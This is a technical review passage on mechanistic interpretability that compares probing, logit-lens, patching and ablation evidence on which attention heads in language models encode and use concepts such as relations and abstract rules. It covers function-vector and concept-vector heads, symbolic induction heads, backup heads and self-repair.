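Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, traced which features in Gemma 2 2B contributed to a probe for toxic language and which contributed to the next token, and found a cleaner separation. Removing the features that contributed only to the probe lowered its average score from 102.5 to 41.3 and never changed the next token. Removing those that contributed only to the next token changed it every time and left the score almost the same. The separation was weaker for truthfulness, where removing the probe's features changed the next token in 25% of cases. A single token is also a narrow test of whether a model uses a concept, because the next word after an insult quoted in a harassment report may not depend on toxicity, while later text might.

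### Steering without a readable answer

The logit lens reads a model's intermediate activity without training a probe. It takes the model's final step, which turns the residual stream into a score for each token, and applies it at an earlier layer. Nadaf compared the lens with function vectors in all 72 combinations of task and model. Steering counted as successful if it gave more than 10% accuracy, and the lens did if, at some layer, its top ten tokens included the right one for more than 10% of questions.

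| | Lens finds the answer | Lens does not find the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Steering works | 58 | 10 |
| Steering fails | 3 | 1 |

Nadaf mostly found answers that the model could be steered towards but that could not be read, the opposite of what Nadaf had expected. In Llama 3.1 8B, adding a function vector at layer 4 made the model name the right capital city 88% of the time. Without the vector, the lens ranked the right city in its top ten for at most 5.6% of countries.

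This mismatch differs from the one between patching and RSA because the lens tests for the answer, such as "Paris", whereas RSA tests for the relation, such as "capital of". A function vector could encode the relation, and later layers could then produce the city. Nadaf favours this view, which agrees with what Todd and colleagues concluded from the weak effect of function vectors in late layers. The lens readings also came from prompts without examples or steering, so the model may not have been retrieving a capital.

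Nadaf's scoring may explain some of the gap. At the last layer, the lens gives the model's own prediction of the next token, so the right city should appear there once steering works. But even with the vector added, the lens showed the right city for at most 7.8% of countries. Steering counted as successful if the city appeared anywhere in the next five tokens, whereas the lens was scored only on the next token. If the model wrote "the city of Paris", steering would count as successful even though the lens could miss the city. Scoring both on the same token would show how much of the gap remains.

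Nadaf also trained small neural networks, which are more powerful decoders, on the same activity and compared them with networks trained on shuffled answers to rule out memorisation. The networks trained on the real answers recovered information about the answer in five of the ten cases where steering worked and the lens failed. In the other five, the information may be absent before steering or stored in a form that these networks could not learn.

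A change in a lens reading is also a poor measure of a component's effect. In *Gathered, Not Admitted* (2026), patching in one layer's attention output from a prompt with a different language moved the reading towards that language, but produced the predicted new answer in only 1 of 80 pairs. Patching the whole residual stream at that layer produced it in 29. Some difference is expected, because the residual stream also contains everything earlier layers have added. But patches to three components moved another version of the reading by nearly the same amount, between 1.63 and 1.83, while their effects on the model's preference between answers differed by a factor of seven.

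## Heads and units that pass both tests

Some components change a model's answer and also encode the variable one would expect. The most detailed evidence comes from *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, in which Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) studied prompts that follow one of two rules, ABA or ABB, with random tokens in place of the letters:

iac ilege iac, ptest yi ptest, ks ixe → ?

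The rule here is ABA, so the answer is "ks". Under ABB it would be "ixe". Llama 3.1 70B, the main model in the study, answered 95% of such prompts correctly after two examples. Because the tokens are random, the model can't have relied on learned associations between them.

### Three kinds of head

Yang and colleagues propose that the model solves these prompts in three steps, each with its own kind of attention head:

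1. *Symbol abstraction heads*, in early layers, act at the last token of each solved example. They attend to the earlier token that matches it and write the role it plays, A or B.
2. *Symbolic induction heads*, in middle layers, act at the end of the prompt. They attend to the last token of each solved example and predict the role of the missing token.
3. *Retrieval heads*, in late layers, find the token with that role in the unfinished example and copy it.

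To find the first two kinds, the researchers patched activity between pairs of prompts like these:

ABA prompt: iac ilege iac, ptest yi ptest, ks ixe → ks

ABB prompt: ilege iac iac, yi ptest ptest, ixe ks → ks

The right answer is "ks" in both, and each solved example ends with the same token in both. What differs is the role of that token. If a head carries the role, copying its output from the ABB prompt into the ABA prompt should make the model apply ABB and answer "ixe", which is wrong for both original prompts. A head that only passes on the answer "ks" can't produce this change. With $f$ for the logits before patching and $f^*$ for those after, the score is

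$$s = \big(f^*[\text{ixe}] - f^*[\text{ks}]\big) - \big(f[\text{ixe}] - f[\text{ks}]\big)$$

Patching at the last token of the solved examples gives the score for abstraction heads, and patching at the end of the prompt gives the score for induction heads. For retrieval heads, the researchers used two prompts with the same rule but swapped "ks" and "ixe", which changed the answer but not the role. They kept only heads whose scores passed a threshold set so that the chance of any head in the model passing by luck was less than 5%.

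These pairs are a more specific test than the average indirect effect (AIE), which can be high for any head that helps to restore the right answer. Even so, across all the heads in Llama 3.1 70B, the symbolic induction score had a correlation of 0.86 with AIE, but only 0.11 with the usual score for induction heads, which continue repeated sequences. Yang and colleagues conclude that symbolic induction heads and function-vector (FV) heads are essentially the same heads.

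The standard AIE barely detects symbol abstraction heads, with a correlation of 0.06, because it replaces a head's output only at the last token of the prompt. Computing the same effect at the last token of each solved example raised the correlation to 0.47.

### Removing them

Yang and colleagues then removed the heads of each kind in order of their scores. The probability of the right answer quickly fell to zero for all three kinds. When they instead removed random heads, or the lowest-scoring heads from the same layers, they had to remove almost every head in the model to get the same result.

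The same-layer control addresses a problem in the 17-model study of sequence patterns, where CV heads might have looked important only because of their layers. But the control is lenient because scores can be negative. The lowest-scoring heads may therefore include some that work against the expected effect, and removing those might even help the model. Random heads from the same layers would be a fairer comparison.

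The pattern also appears in other models. The researchers tested 12 more, and the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 models all solved the task almost perfectly with ten examples and had significant heads of all three kinds. The four GPT-2 models did poorly and showed no robust sign of symbol abstraction heads.

### What the selected heads encode

After selecting the heads, Yang and colleagues used representational similarity analysis (RSA) to describe them. They made four prompts from each of 40 sets of tokens, so that each token appeared in both roles. They then averaged the similarities over the heads of each kind, weighting heads with larger causal effects more heavily. The table shows how well the results correlated with two predictions, one that outputs are similar when the role is the same and the other that they are similar when the token is the same.

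| Heads | Same role | Same token |
|---|---|---|
| Symbol abstraction | 0.56 | 0.24 |
| Symbolic induction | 0.69 | 0.03 |
| Retrieval | 0.11 | 0.35 |

The differences between the rows fit the proposal well. The first two kinds of head mostly follow the role, and retrieval heads mostly follow the token. The parts inside retrieval heads also fit the proposal when analyzed the same way. Their queries, which determine what the heads attend to, followed the role (0.57 against 0.06), while their values, the content the heads copy, followed the token (0.55 against 0.07).

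The differences between the columns are less meaningful. At the end of the prompt, half of all pairs share a role, but only 80 of the 12,720 pairs share an answer token. If sharing a token made two outputs exactly as similar as sharing a role does, the correlations would be 0.99 for role and 0.08 for token, because so few pairs share a token. The token correlation of 0.03 for symbolic induction heads therefore doesn't show that their outputs don't depend on the token, and Yang and colleagues saw traces of token identity in the similarities.

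Their decoding test is better evidence. They trained a linear probe to tell the two roles apart on prompts with one set of tokens, then tested it on prompts with completely different tokens. It was right 98.6% of the time for symbol abstraction heads and 98.1% for symbolic induction heads, so these heads' representation of the role carries over to new tokens. The causal selection did not guarantee this result, because it only requires a head's output to differ between ABA and ABB. Each patch was between two prompts made of the same tokens, so a head with a separate code for every set of tokens could also have been selected.

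The match with "same role" was also better on prompts the model answered correctly than on those it got wrong (0.63 against 0.49 for symbolic induction heads, and 0.52 against 0.47 for symbol abstraction heads). We would expect this if the model relied on the representation, although harder prompts could lower both accuracy and the match.

Even if symbolic induction heads are FV heads, this result is compatible with Opiełka and colleagues' finding that FV heads group prompts mainly by format. Every prompt in Yang and colleagues' experiment had the same layout, so format could not dominate. FV heads can represent a role in the same way for "ks" and "ptest" and still represent it differently in a multiple-choice question.

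### Selecting first and describing later

Yang and colleagues asked what the causally important heads encode. Opiełka and colleagues ranked every head by each method separately and found little overlap between the top-ranked heads. Both results could hold for the same model and task.

In an imaginary model with 1,000 heads, 320 encode the role equally well, including the 20 heads with the largest causal effects. A researcher who selects these 20 by patching and then runs RSA will find the role in all of them. If another researcher ranks all the heads by RSA, the top 20 will be a more or less random draw from the 320 and will include, on average, only 20 × 20/320 = 1.25 of the causally important heads. The first researcher will report that the methods agree, while the second will report that they find different heads.

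First selecting the heads that affect the answer is the right approach for explaining how a model produces it. This approach doesn't show how many other heads encode the same thing but have little effect, or whether one could have found the important heads from their representations alone.

There is also weaker evidence for the agreement on word relations, where the separate rankings disagreed. Yang and colleagues ran their patching experiments, but not RSA, on antonyms and synonyms. They again used pairs with the same answer, such as "energetic : idle" among antonyms and "lazy : idle" among synonyms. Symbolic induction heads' scores in the two patching directions had a correlation of −0.63, compared with 0.54 for ABA and ABB.

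The researchers interpret this as some specialisation, with different heads serving different relations. A less interesting possibility is that a head carries only the meaning of the question word. Suppose "energetic" makes the wrong answer "active" more likely. Copying the head's output from the antonym prompt into the synonym prompt would then push the model towards "active", which counts as a success, and copying it the other way would have the opposite effect. The head would score high in one direction and negative in the other without representing either relation. Averaging the two directions would cancel this effect. Yang and colleagues did this for ABA and ABB, but they reported antonyms and synonyms separately because the scores disagreed.

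### Swapping the rule

If a head or layer represents a rule independently of the tokens, its average output over some prompts should be able to change the rule the model follows in others. In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) tested this in small transformers they trained from scratch on ABA and ABB sequences. They first repeated the earlier steps, and patching picked out three heads in the first layer. Their outputs were similar for sequences with the same rule, whatever the tokens.

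They then averaged the residual stream at the third token over many ABA examples and over many ABB examples. Call the averages at layer $\ell$ $\hat{e}_{A,\ell}$ and $\hat{e}_{B,\ell}$. To turn an ABA prompt into an ABB prompt, they changed the stream $z_\ell$ at that token, in every layer at once:

$$z_\ell \leftarrow z_\ell - \hat{e}_{A,\ell} + \hat{e}_{B,\ell}$$

The flip rate is the share of prompts on which the model then gives the answer that the other rule requires. It reached 100% in models trained on at least 100,000 different examples. This clearly shows that the model has a reusable representation of the rule, since the averages contain almost nothing about the tokens in the test prompt. But the three heads may not supply all of that representation, because the swap changes the whole residual stream at that position.

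Models could answer correctly without such a representation. Li and Webb also trained models on data in which every token always had the same role, so the models could memorize each token's role. These models were almost perfect on new examples of the same sort, but their flip rate was close to zero, compared with 98% when tokens could take either role. With a vocabulary of 100 tokens, models trained on two rules reached 95% accuracy with a flip rate of 5%. Training on ten rules instead raised the flip rate to 95%.

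Patching can also supply a rule that a prompt does not show. Wessel, in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, traced the same three steps in three model families and patched activity between prompts with different numbers of examples. This raised accuracy from 1% to 56% on prompts without examples and from 17% to 88% on prompts with one. The causal effect of individual heads grew by up to eight times between one and ten examples, so a head could miss the threshold on a short prompt but pass it on a longer one.

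### Units that respond to language

Researchers can also start with what a component responds to and then test whether the model needs it. A standard brain-imaging procedure identifies language areas as the regions that respond more to language than to control input. In 2024, AlKhamissi and colleagues applied this procedure to the units of language models, the individual numbers that make up a layer's activity. According to *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (2025), removing the selected units significantly impaired the models on language tasks. In Llama 3.1 70B, by contrast, removing the heads that best matched human brain recordings did about as little damage as removing random heads.

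Responding more to language is a much looser condition than having a high concept score, because it separates only two broad kinds of input and nearly everything a language model does involves language. A unit needed to process all text could pass both tests without encoding anything more specific.

The 2025 study extends the procedure to social and mathematical reasoning in 16 models with 3 to 90 billion parameters. It compares removing the selected units with removing random units and with removing the units that respond least. The last comparison is a useful addition because a strong response would be a poor guide to which units matter if removing the least responsive units did just as much damage.

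### Matching objects or relations in pictures

The two kinds of test can also agree on roughly where in a model something happens. In *Matching Object or Relation?*, Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2026) gave vision-language models a task from developmental psychology. The model sees two sample pictures with a made-up name, for instance two rows of shapes in the order small, large, small, then chooses which of two further pictures should get the same name. One has the same pattern with new shapes, and the other reuses the old shapes in a different pattern. Young children tend to choose the picture with the same shapes, while adults tend to choose the one with the same pattern.

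The researchers recorded the residual stream at the last token of each picture and measured at each layer whether the samples were more similar to the relational match or to the object match. In the 4- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Qwen 3.5, the object match was closer in early layers. The relational match became closer about 45% of the way through the smaller model and 30% of the way through the larger one. The smaller model chose the relational match 77% of the time, and the larger one chose it 89% of the time. In the 0.8-billion-parameter version, the object match was closer throughout, and the model chose at chance.

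Part of the apparent competition between the two processes comes from how the layers are scored. The predicted patterns for "object" and "relation" have a correlation of −0.5, so a layer that perfectly follows objects automatically scores −0.5 for relations. The smallest model's relational score, about −0.6, is only slightly more negative.

For the causal test, Minegishi and colleagues used two versions of each problem, with the relational match as picture A in one and picture B in the other. They patched one head at a time at the position where the model answers. In Gemma 4 26B, which has 30 layers, two heads stood out. One in layer 12 favoured the object match and one in layer 28 favoured the relational match, the same order as in the similarity analysis. In five other models, the strongest relational head was between 51% and 87% of the way through the layers.

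The two methods agree only about order. The similarities came from whole layers at the picture tokens, while the patches changed single heads at the answer position, so no component was tested both ways. The result for the head in layer 28 also has a simpler explanation. The two versions of a problem differ in which letter is right, so a late head that merely passed on the model's decision, "A" or "B", would give the same result in this experiment as a relational head, even if other parts of the model had done all the comparing.

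Zeroing the three strongest relational heads in Gemma 4 26B lowered how often it chose the relational match from 100% to 50%, which is chance. The model may have lost the relation, or it may have become unable to report its decision. Removing the same heads also did more damage than removing three random ones on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles that require a whole grid as the answer. This counts against the idea that the heads only handle the letters A and B. But the random heads could come from any layer, so location may explain part of the difference.

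When the model reasoned in writing before answering, it chose the relational match every time even with these three heads removed. Whether a head is necessary can therefore depend on how the model is asked to answer, even when the pictures are the same.

### Heads that pass both tests but do not transfer the operation

The strictest test in this group is whether a head's activity can transfer an operation, such as addition, to a prompt that calls for a different one. Quirke applied it to Qwen 2.5 7B, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B on questions about arithmetic, comparisons, digits, dates and clock times.

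Quirke first zeroed each head and looked for those whose removal hurt one kind of question more than any other. Including a sixth kind, factual recall, there were 18 combinations of model and question type. Removing the best five heads did clearly selective damage in 13 of them. A simple probe on the outputs of these sets of five heads then identified the kind of question with 76% to 93% accuracy.

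These heads therefore matter and have readable content. But each type of question had its own fixed wording, such as "What time is it" or "Which date comes", so the probe may only have picked up the wording. The operation within a question type was sometimes much harder to read. In Mistral, a probe on the five heads selected for comparisons identified the question type 91% of the time, but a probe on the leading head alone identified the operation, such as "largest" or "closest", only 4% of the time. For dates, the five-head probe identified the question type 93% of the time, while the leading-head probe identified the operation 56% of the time, with only two possible operations, "before" and "after".

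Quirke then ran two more tests. The first was to remove a head and restore its own activity at the question's tokens, to see how much of the damage this repaired. The second was to copy the head's activity from a question with one operation into a matched question with another. If the head carries the operation, the model should now favour the answer to the question the activity came from.

The clock-time questions in Qwen looked promising. Removing the best five heads made the right answer about 6.5 times less likely on these questions, compared with at most 1.6 times on other kinds. Restoring the leading head at the question tokens repaired 82% of the damage from its removal, compared with only 6% at the answer tokens. Quirke then copied that head's activity from an addition question ("hours after") into a subtraction question ("hours before"). This raised the log-probability of the addition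 question's answer by 1.209, more than tripling its probability.

A control experiment casts doubt on whether this was a transfer of addition. Quirke also copied the head's activity between two questions that required the *same* operation, and the log-probability of the first question's answer still rose by 1.338. Unrelated candidate answers became more likely as well. The head seems to carry a broad mixture of information about the question, which is plausible for a head in the first layer, where the residual stream holds little more than the vectors for individual words.

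Other heads that were just as easy to restore had almost no effect when moved, or a small effect in the wrong direction.

| Head | Damage repaired by restoring it at the question | Change in log-probability of the other question's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, clock times | 82% | +1.209 (same-operation control: +1.338) |
| Llama, digits | 100% | +0.001 |
| Llama, comparisons, layer 8 | 95% | −0.21 |
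| Llama, comparisons, layer 6 | 104% | −0.02 |
| Mistral, dates | 102% | +0.001 |

None of the heads that Quirke tested in this way transferred its operation cleanly. This is less surprising for the Mistral heads, since their outputs barely revealed the operation. A better example is the direction that separates addition from subtraction in Qwen's residual stream on problems such as $(a + b) \times c$. A probe could easily read the operation, but adding the direction never produced the other operation's answer in 32 attempts each way. In one of these two sets of attempts, the added vector hardly affected the output, so only the other set is a real test.

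Quirke ran the full set of transfer controls on only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and question type (leaving out factual recall). These covered each model and each of those question types at least once.

To check that the method could detect a transfer, Quirke also tried it on cases where a transfer should work. Adding a function vector to Qwen raised its success on comparison questions from 27% to 80% when the prompt left the operation open, but had no effect when the prompt asked for the opposite operation. Quirke also trained three tiny models to add and subtract. In one of them, a single internal state carried the operation, and replacing it switched the answer 94% of the time, compared with 33% for the strongest random control. The other two models did not form such a state, so Quirke could not use them to test the method.

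These checks did not cover the main experiment's setting, large models with an explicit competing instruction. The failures there could mean that the heads don't carry the operation, or that a single head can't override the rest of the prompt. Yang and colleagues' heads did have an effect despite competing examples, and they shifted the model towards an answer that was right for neither prompt. Copying broad context from one prompt to the other would not easily explain that. But their score measures a shift between two logits, which can occur without the change in the model's top answer that Quirke required. In Llama 3.1 70B, the largest shifts from single symbolic induction heads were only about one logit, compared with about seven in the 8B version. Running both experiments with the same criterion would show whether the results differ because of the heads or only because of how success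 was measured.

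## Why the two methods can select different heads

The mismatch on word relations has two parts. FV heads have large patching effects, but their outputs group prompts mainly by format. CV heads group prompts by concept, but patching in their outputs barely changes the answer. Explaining one part may not explain the other. For example, if format dominates an FV head's output, the head will get a low concept score, but that doesn't explain why CV heads have such small effects.

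### How FV heads could carry a concept and score low

A large format component lowers a head's concept score even if the head also carries the concept. This is more than a quirk of one scoring method, because networks can compute exactly the same function with very different similarities among their hidden activities. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, proved this for networks with two layers of weights and no nonlinear steps. Such a network turns an input $x$ into hidden activity $W_1 x$ and then into the output $W_2 W_1 x$. For any invertible matrix $Q$, the change

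$$W_1 \rightarrow Q W_1, \qquad W_2 \rightarrow W_2 Q^{-1}$$

leaves the output as it was, because $Q^{-1}$ cancels $Q$. But the matrix of similarities among the hidden activities, here measured by dot products, goes from $X^\top W_1^\top W_1 X$ to $X^\top W_1^\top Q^\top Q\, W_1 X$, where the columns of $X$ are the inputs.

Head A and Head B from the earlier four-prompt example differ in just this way. Head A writes 3 units of concept and 1 of language. Dividing the concept part by 3 and multiplying the language part by 3 turns it into Head B. Later weights can undo both changes exactly, so the output stays the same, but the concept score on the four prompts falls from 0.87 to 0.

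Braun and colleagues show that a network can perform the same task with very different hidden activities. For a network that learns where items belong in a hierarchy, they chose weights that solve the task perfectly while the items' hidden activities form the outline of an elephant. The same hidden activities can also support different functions.

In networks with the smallest possible weights, the training data completely determine the similarities, so this freedom disappears. Robustness to noise in the weights also requires a task-specific representation, but robustness to noisy inputs and good generalisation do not. Language model training usually penalises large weights, so real models probably have less freedom than the theorem allows. Even with the smallest possible weights, though, the similarities reflect the structure of both the inputs and the task, so format could still strongly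 influence them.

If this explains why FV heads score low, a probe trained on their outputs in one format should also work on their outputs in another. Nobody has yet tested this on word relations.

Short lists of top heads can also exaggerate the separation. If patching effects and concept scores were normally distributed with a correlation of 0.4 across the 5,120 heads of a large model, the two top-100 lists would share only about 12 heads, and the two top-five lists would share 0.15 heads on average. The real top-100 lists share 13 heads in Qwen 2.5 72B and 6 in Llama 3.1 70B, which would correspond to correlations of roughly 0.4 and 0.2. The comparison is rough because real patching effects cluster near zero, but an overlap of zero among the top five is compatible with a moderate relationship. Yin and Steinhardt found that FV heads ranked fairly high for induction even though the top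 lists hardly overlapped, so it would help to know where FV heads stand in the full concept ranking.

### What the two rankings leave open

None of this explains why patching CV heads has little effect. These heads may detect the concept while FV heads produce the answer, or they may be backups that act only when other heads fail. They may also affect the answer only as a group, or carry the concept as a by-product that no later component uses.

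Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) help explain why we can't settle this with the existing scores. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, they use the computer scientist Judea Pearl's three levels of causal question to examine what evidence at each level supports. Their example is a model that refuses some requests.

| Level | Evidence | What it supports | What it does not support |
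|---|---|---|---|
| Association | A layer's activity predicts refusal | Refusal is decodable from this layer | This layer computes refusal |
| Intervention | Changing the activity changes how often the model refuses | The change affects refusal under the tested conditions | This is *the* refusal mechanism, or it will work on new kinds of prompt |
| Counterfactual | On one prompt that the model answered, a certain change would have made it refuse | A claim about that run | The same claim about other prompts |

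A concept score is evidence of association, so a high score doesn't show that a head computes the relation. An average indirect effect (AIE) is evidence from an intervention, but a high AIE doesn't rule out other heads that also compute the relation. Joshi and colleagues consider counterfactual claims largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. This seems too pessimistic for a single prompt, because a researcher can rerun it with any chosen change to the model's activity, though it is harder to know what the changed activity represents.

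Joshi and colleagues use the term "equivalence class" for a set of hypotheses that the available measurements cannot distinguish. The four explanations nearly form such a class, so ranking the heads of more models with the same two methods would do little to distinguish them. Other interventions would help, because the explanations predict different results for them.

| Explanation | Patch many CV heads together into a corrupted run | Remove CV heads, leave FV heads intact | Remove CV heads after removing FV heads |
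|---|---|---|---|
| Detection for FV heads | Answer recovers | Accuracy falls | Little further loss |
| Backup | Little change | Little change | Large further loss |
| Joint action, without FV heads | Answer recovers | Accuracy falls | Further loss |
| By-product | Little change | Little change | Little further loss |

The 17-model study of sequence patterns comes closest to the experiment in the third column. Its result favours detection or joint action, but overlap with FV heads or a difference in layers could also explain it.

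### Detection and execution

Opiełka and colleagues suggest that CV heads may recognise the relation while FV heads apply it in the required format. They point to a similar division in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* by Lindsey and colleagues (2025), who found that some features are active whenever a text mentions capital cities and others become active just before the model names one.

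*Emergence and Effectiveness of Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (Han, Song and colleagues, 2024) describes in-context learning as encoding a task and then decoding it into an answer. Han and colleagues trained a 12-layer transformer on regression problems with 16 input numbers. Only four of the inputs affected the output, and there were four possible sets of these relevant inputs. A model that identifies which set applies needs about four examples to solve a problem; otherwise it may need 16.

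During training, the activity at layer 5 gradually separated by set, and the error dropped at the same points. Han and colleagues then replaced this activity with the average for a chosen set. Partway through training, when one set had separated from the other three, patching among those three had little effect, but patching between them and the separated set sharply raised the error. By the end of training, patching in the average for the right set lowered the error, while the average for any other set raised it. The small model therefore used its encoding of the task. But these patches replaced the whole residual stream at layer 5, so they don't show that separate heads encode and decode.

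If CV heads supply the relation to FV heads, restoring a CV head in a corrupted run should make the FV heads above it respond. There are several reasons why this might hardly happen:

- Many heads may detect the relation, so that each supplies only a small part of the signal.
- Some CV heads may come too late. On sequence patterns in Llama 3.1 70B, the 150 heads with the highest concept scores lie in layers 22 to 39, with a median of 33. At least half of them therefore come after the FV head in layer 31 that stood out in every cross-format patch on word relations. The comparison mixes two tasks, but a head cannot affect earlier layers in either.
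- The important detection may happen at the solved examples, as it does in Yang and colleagues' symbol abstraction heads, which the standard AIE barely detects.

Detection would fit the finding that concept vectors can contain the right relation when the model's answer is wrong. It fits less well with the failure of concept vectors on prompts without examples, because FV heads should be able to act on a strong signal for "antonym", though they might still lack information about the format. Opiełka and colleagues also note that the two sets of heads lie in similar layers, which suggests that they work in parallel. But the heads are spread over 18 layers, so one could easily feed another.

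Path patching could test this directly. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien et al., 2022) introduced the technique, which changes what one head passes to selected later heads without changing its other direct effects. One could give the FV heads the clean outputs of the CV heads at every token of a corrupted prompt. If the FV heads' outputs then moved towards their clean values and the right answer became more likely, CV heads would be supplying something that FV heads use.

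### Backup heads

Opiełka and colleagues also suggest that CV heads belong to a backup circuit. Wang and colleagues had found backup heads in GPT-2 small, using the sentences about John and Mary. Three "name mover" heads copy the right name to the output, but removing all three lowered the logit difference between the names by only 5%, because eight other heads took over the copying. Before the removal, four of the eight already behaved much like name movers, and the other four had various other attention patterns.

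McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found similar compensation, now usually called self-repair, in a 7-billion-parameter model completing factual statements. When they disabled one attention layer, a later attention layer contributed more to the answer, and late MLP layers, which normally lower the leading answer's score, lowered it less. In the middle layers, these two responses made up for about 70% of the drop in the answer's logit. Wang and colleagues had suspected that backups come from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network. But the model in *The Hydra Effect* was trained without dropout, which rules it out as a general explanation.

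A backup head that always duplicated the FV heads would have a high AIE, because patching in its clean output would restore the answer, as with either head of an OR gate. The backup explanation therefore works only if the backup heads have little effect in clean runs. They must still produce some output in those runs, because the concept scores also come from clean runs, but a head can get a high concept score even if its outputs are too small to affect the answer until something amplifies them.

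The evidence is mostly against the idea that CV heads act as backups for FV heads. Removing the top FV heads took Llama 3.1 70B below chance on sequence patterns, so any backups it has for that task work poorly. Opiełka and colleagues also report that function vectors and concept vectors are orthogonal even within one format. A head that takes over from another should have a similar effect on later layers, most simply by writing in a similar direction. However, the outputs of CV heads could change once the FV heads are removed, so one would have to measure them again.

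Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, provide a suitable test. They remove a head $u$ twice, once from the intact model and once after removing a primary set $S$, and calculate

$$\mathrm{comp}_u(S) = \mathcal{E}(\delta z_{u \mid S}) - \mathcal{E}(\delta z_u)$$

Here $\delta z_u$ is the change in the logits from removing $u$ from the intact model, $\delta z_{u \mid S}$ is the change from removing $u$ when $S$ is already missing, and $\mathcal{E}$ measures the size of a change. A head with an effect of 0.1 in the intact model and 2.0 after $S$ is removed scores 1.9, while a head with an effect of 2.0 in both cases scores 0, however important it is.

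Gong and colleagues prove that measurements of the intact model alone can fail to distinguish a fully dormant backup head from an irrelevant one. Their score instead measures heads after three others have been removed. In GPT-2 small, it ranked a random backup head above a random other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best score from the intact model. The figure fell to 40% when they removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, so the score depends on which heads are removed.

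For word relations, $S$ would be the top FV heads, and the question would be whether the effects of CV heads grow more than those of other heads in the same layers. $S$ would have to be small enough that the model keeps some accuracy, so that further drops can be measured.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, dispute the idea that backups switch on at all. They asked four models to judge statements as true or false and varied the signal in the one or two neurons that mattered most. On their scale, $\lambda$ is 1 for the normal signal, 0 for no signal and −1 for the opposite one. The contribution of a later component $r$ to the right answer followed a straight line:

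$$E_r(\lambda) = \mathrm{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

Suppose that $\mathrm{own}_r$ is 0.5 and $\gamma_r$ is −1. The component then contributes −0.5 in a normal run and +0.5 without the signal. The increase occurs because the component stops working against the answer, though it can look like compensation for the lost signal. Of the 81 components that the main neurons could affect, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. The line also predicted the results for intermediate signal strengths that Ahmad and colleagues had not used to fit it.

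Both kinds of compensation may occur together. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026), removing ten retrieval heads one by one from Pythia 410M steadily increased the contribution of backup heads and almost eliminated the suppression from heads that normally lower a copied word's score.

If CV heads worked against the answer in this way, patching their clean outputs into a corrupted prompt should make the right answer less likely. Ranking by AIE would put them at the bottom, although measuring probability can hide them. The published distribution of effects peaks at zero and has a long tail only on the positive side, so there is no sign of such heads so far. Checking the sign of each CV head's effect on the log-probability would be a better test and would need no new kind of experiment.

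### Joint action

CV heads could also matter in ordinary runs but have effects that are too small, or too dependent on each other, for patching to detect one at a time. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026) gives the general reason. The effect of patching several components together is the sum of their separate effects plus interactions, and these can arise within every pair and every larger subset. For two heads, the interaction is

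$$I_{AB} = \Delta_{AB} - \Delta_A - \Delta_B$$

where $\Delta_{AB}$ is the effect of patching both. With an AND gate, the separate effects are zero and the interaction is the whole effect. Interactions can be large in practice too. In GPT-2 small, Gong and colleagues found that removing the name movers and their backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the two removals added up.

Heads can appear to act only jointly even if their contributions simply add up. Suppose a model is choosing between two answers, the right answer is 6 logits behind, and each of 20 CV heads adds 0.3 logits to it. Patching in one head raises the probability of the right answer from 0.25% to 0.33%, which would be too small a gain to distinguish from noise. Twenty such gains add up to less than 2 percentage points, but patching in all 20 heads together raises the probability to 50%. On the log-probability scale,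 each head's individual effect would have been visible.

Removing CV heads in groups caused losses, and amplified concept vectors succeeded on mixed prompts. Both results are consistent with the heads acting together. But steering Llama 3.1 8B worked best with one head, so in that model amplifying the vector was enough, without combining heads. Concept vectors also failed on prompts without examples, which suggests that CV heads, even together, don't carry everything needed to start a task.

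One could test whether CV heads act jointly by patching the top 5, 20 and 100 into corrupted prompts at their natural strength, leaving out any that are also top FV heads. Patching random sets of heads from the same layers would show how much of the recovery is specific to CV heads.

### By-products

The remaining possibility is that CV heads carry the concept but the model doesn't use it. Pinier and colleagues suggest something similar about the attention pattern of novelty heads, but not about CV heads.

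*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes one way structure could appear in a head's output and then disappear. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3, each layer tends to partly cancel what the previous layer wrote. The cosine similarity between the contributions of neighbouring layers averages about −0.2, so if the two contributions are equally long, the later one cancels about a fifth of the earlier one. This is too little to erase a concept, but the cancellation is uneven, and in some directions it is complete. Patrawala and colleagues interpret this as layers adding candidate features that the next layer may remove, and they suggest it helps explain why steering needs such strong vectors. The effect is strongest in the first two-thirds of the layers, which is also where Llama 3.1 70B has its CV heads for sequence patterns.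 It is unknown whether the concept directions are among those the next layer cancels.

A strict version of the by-product explanation is hard to reconcile with steering, because later layers respond to sufficiently strong concept vectors. A weaker version, that the signal has no effect at its natural strength, is still possible. The concept might also be useful for something the experiments did not measure. Attention heads at later positions can read the activity at the current token, so a representation of "antonym" could help the model predict later words without affecting its prediction of the next one.

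One could test the weaker version by replacing the output of each top CV head in an antonym prompt with that head's average output over synonym prompts in the same format. This keeps the format and the typical size of the output and changes little except the relation. If replacing the outputs of all of the top 100 CV heads left the next several tokens unchanged, the by-product explanation would look quite strong for this task. If it made synonyms more likely, the model would have to be using the relation in these heads at close to its natural strength.
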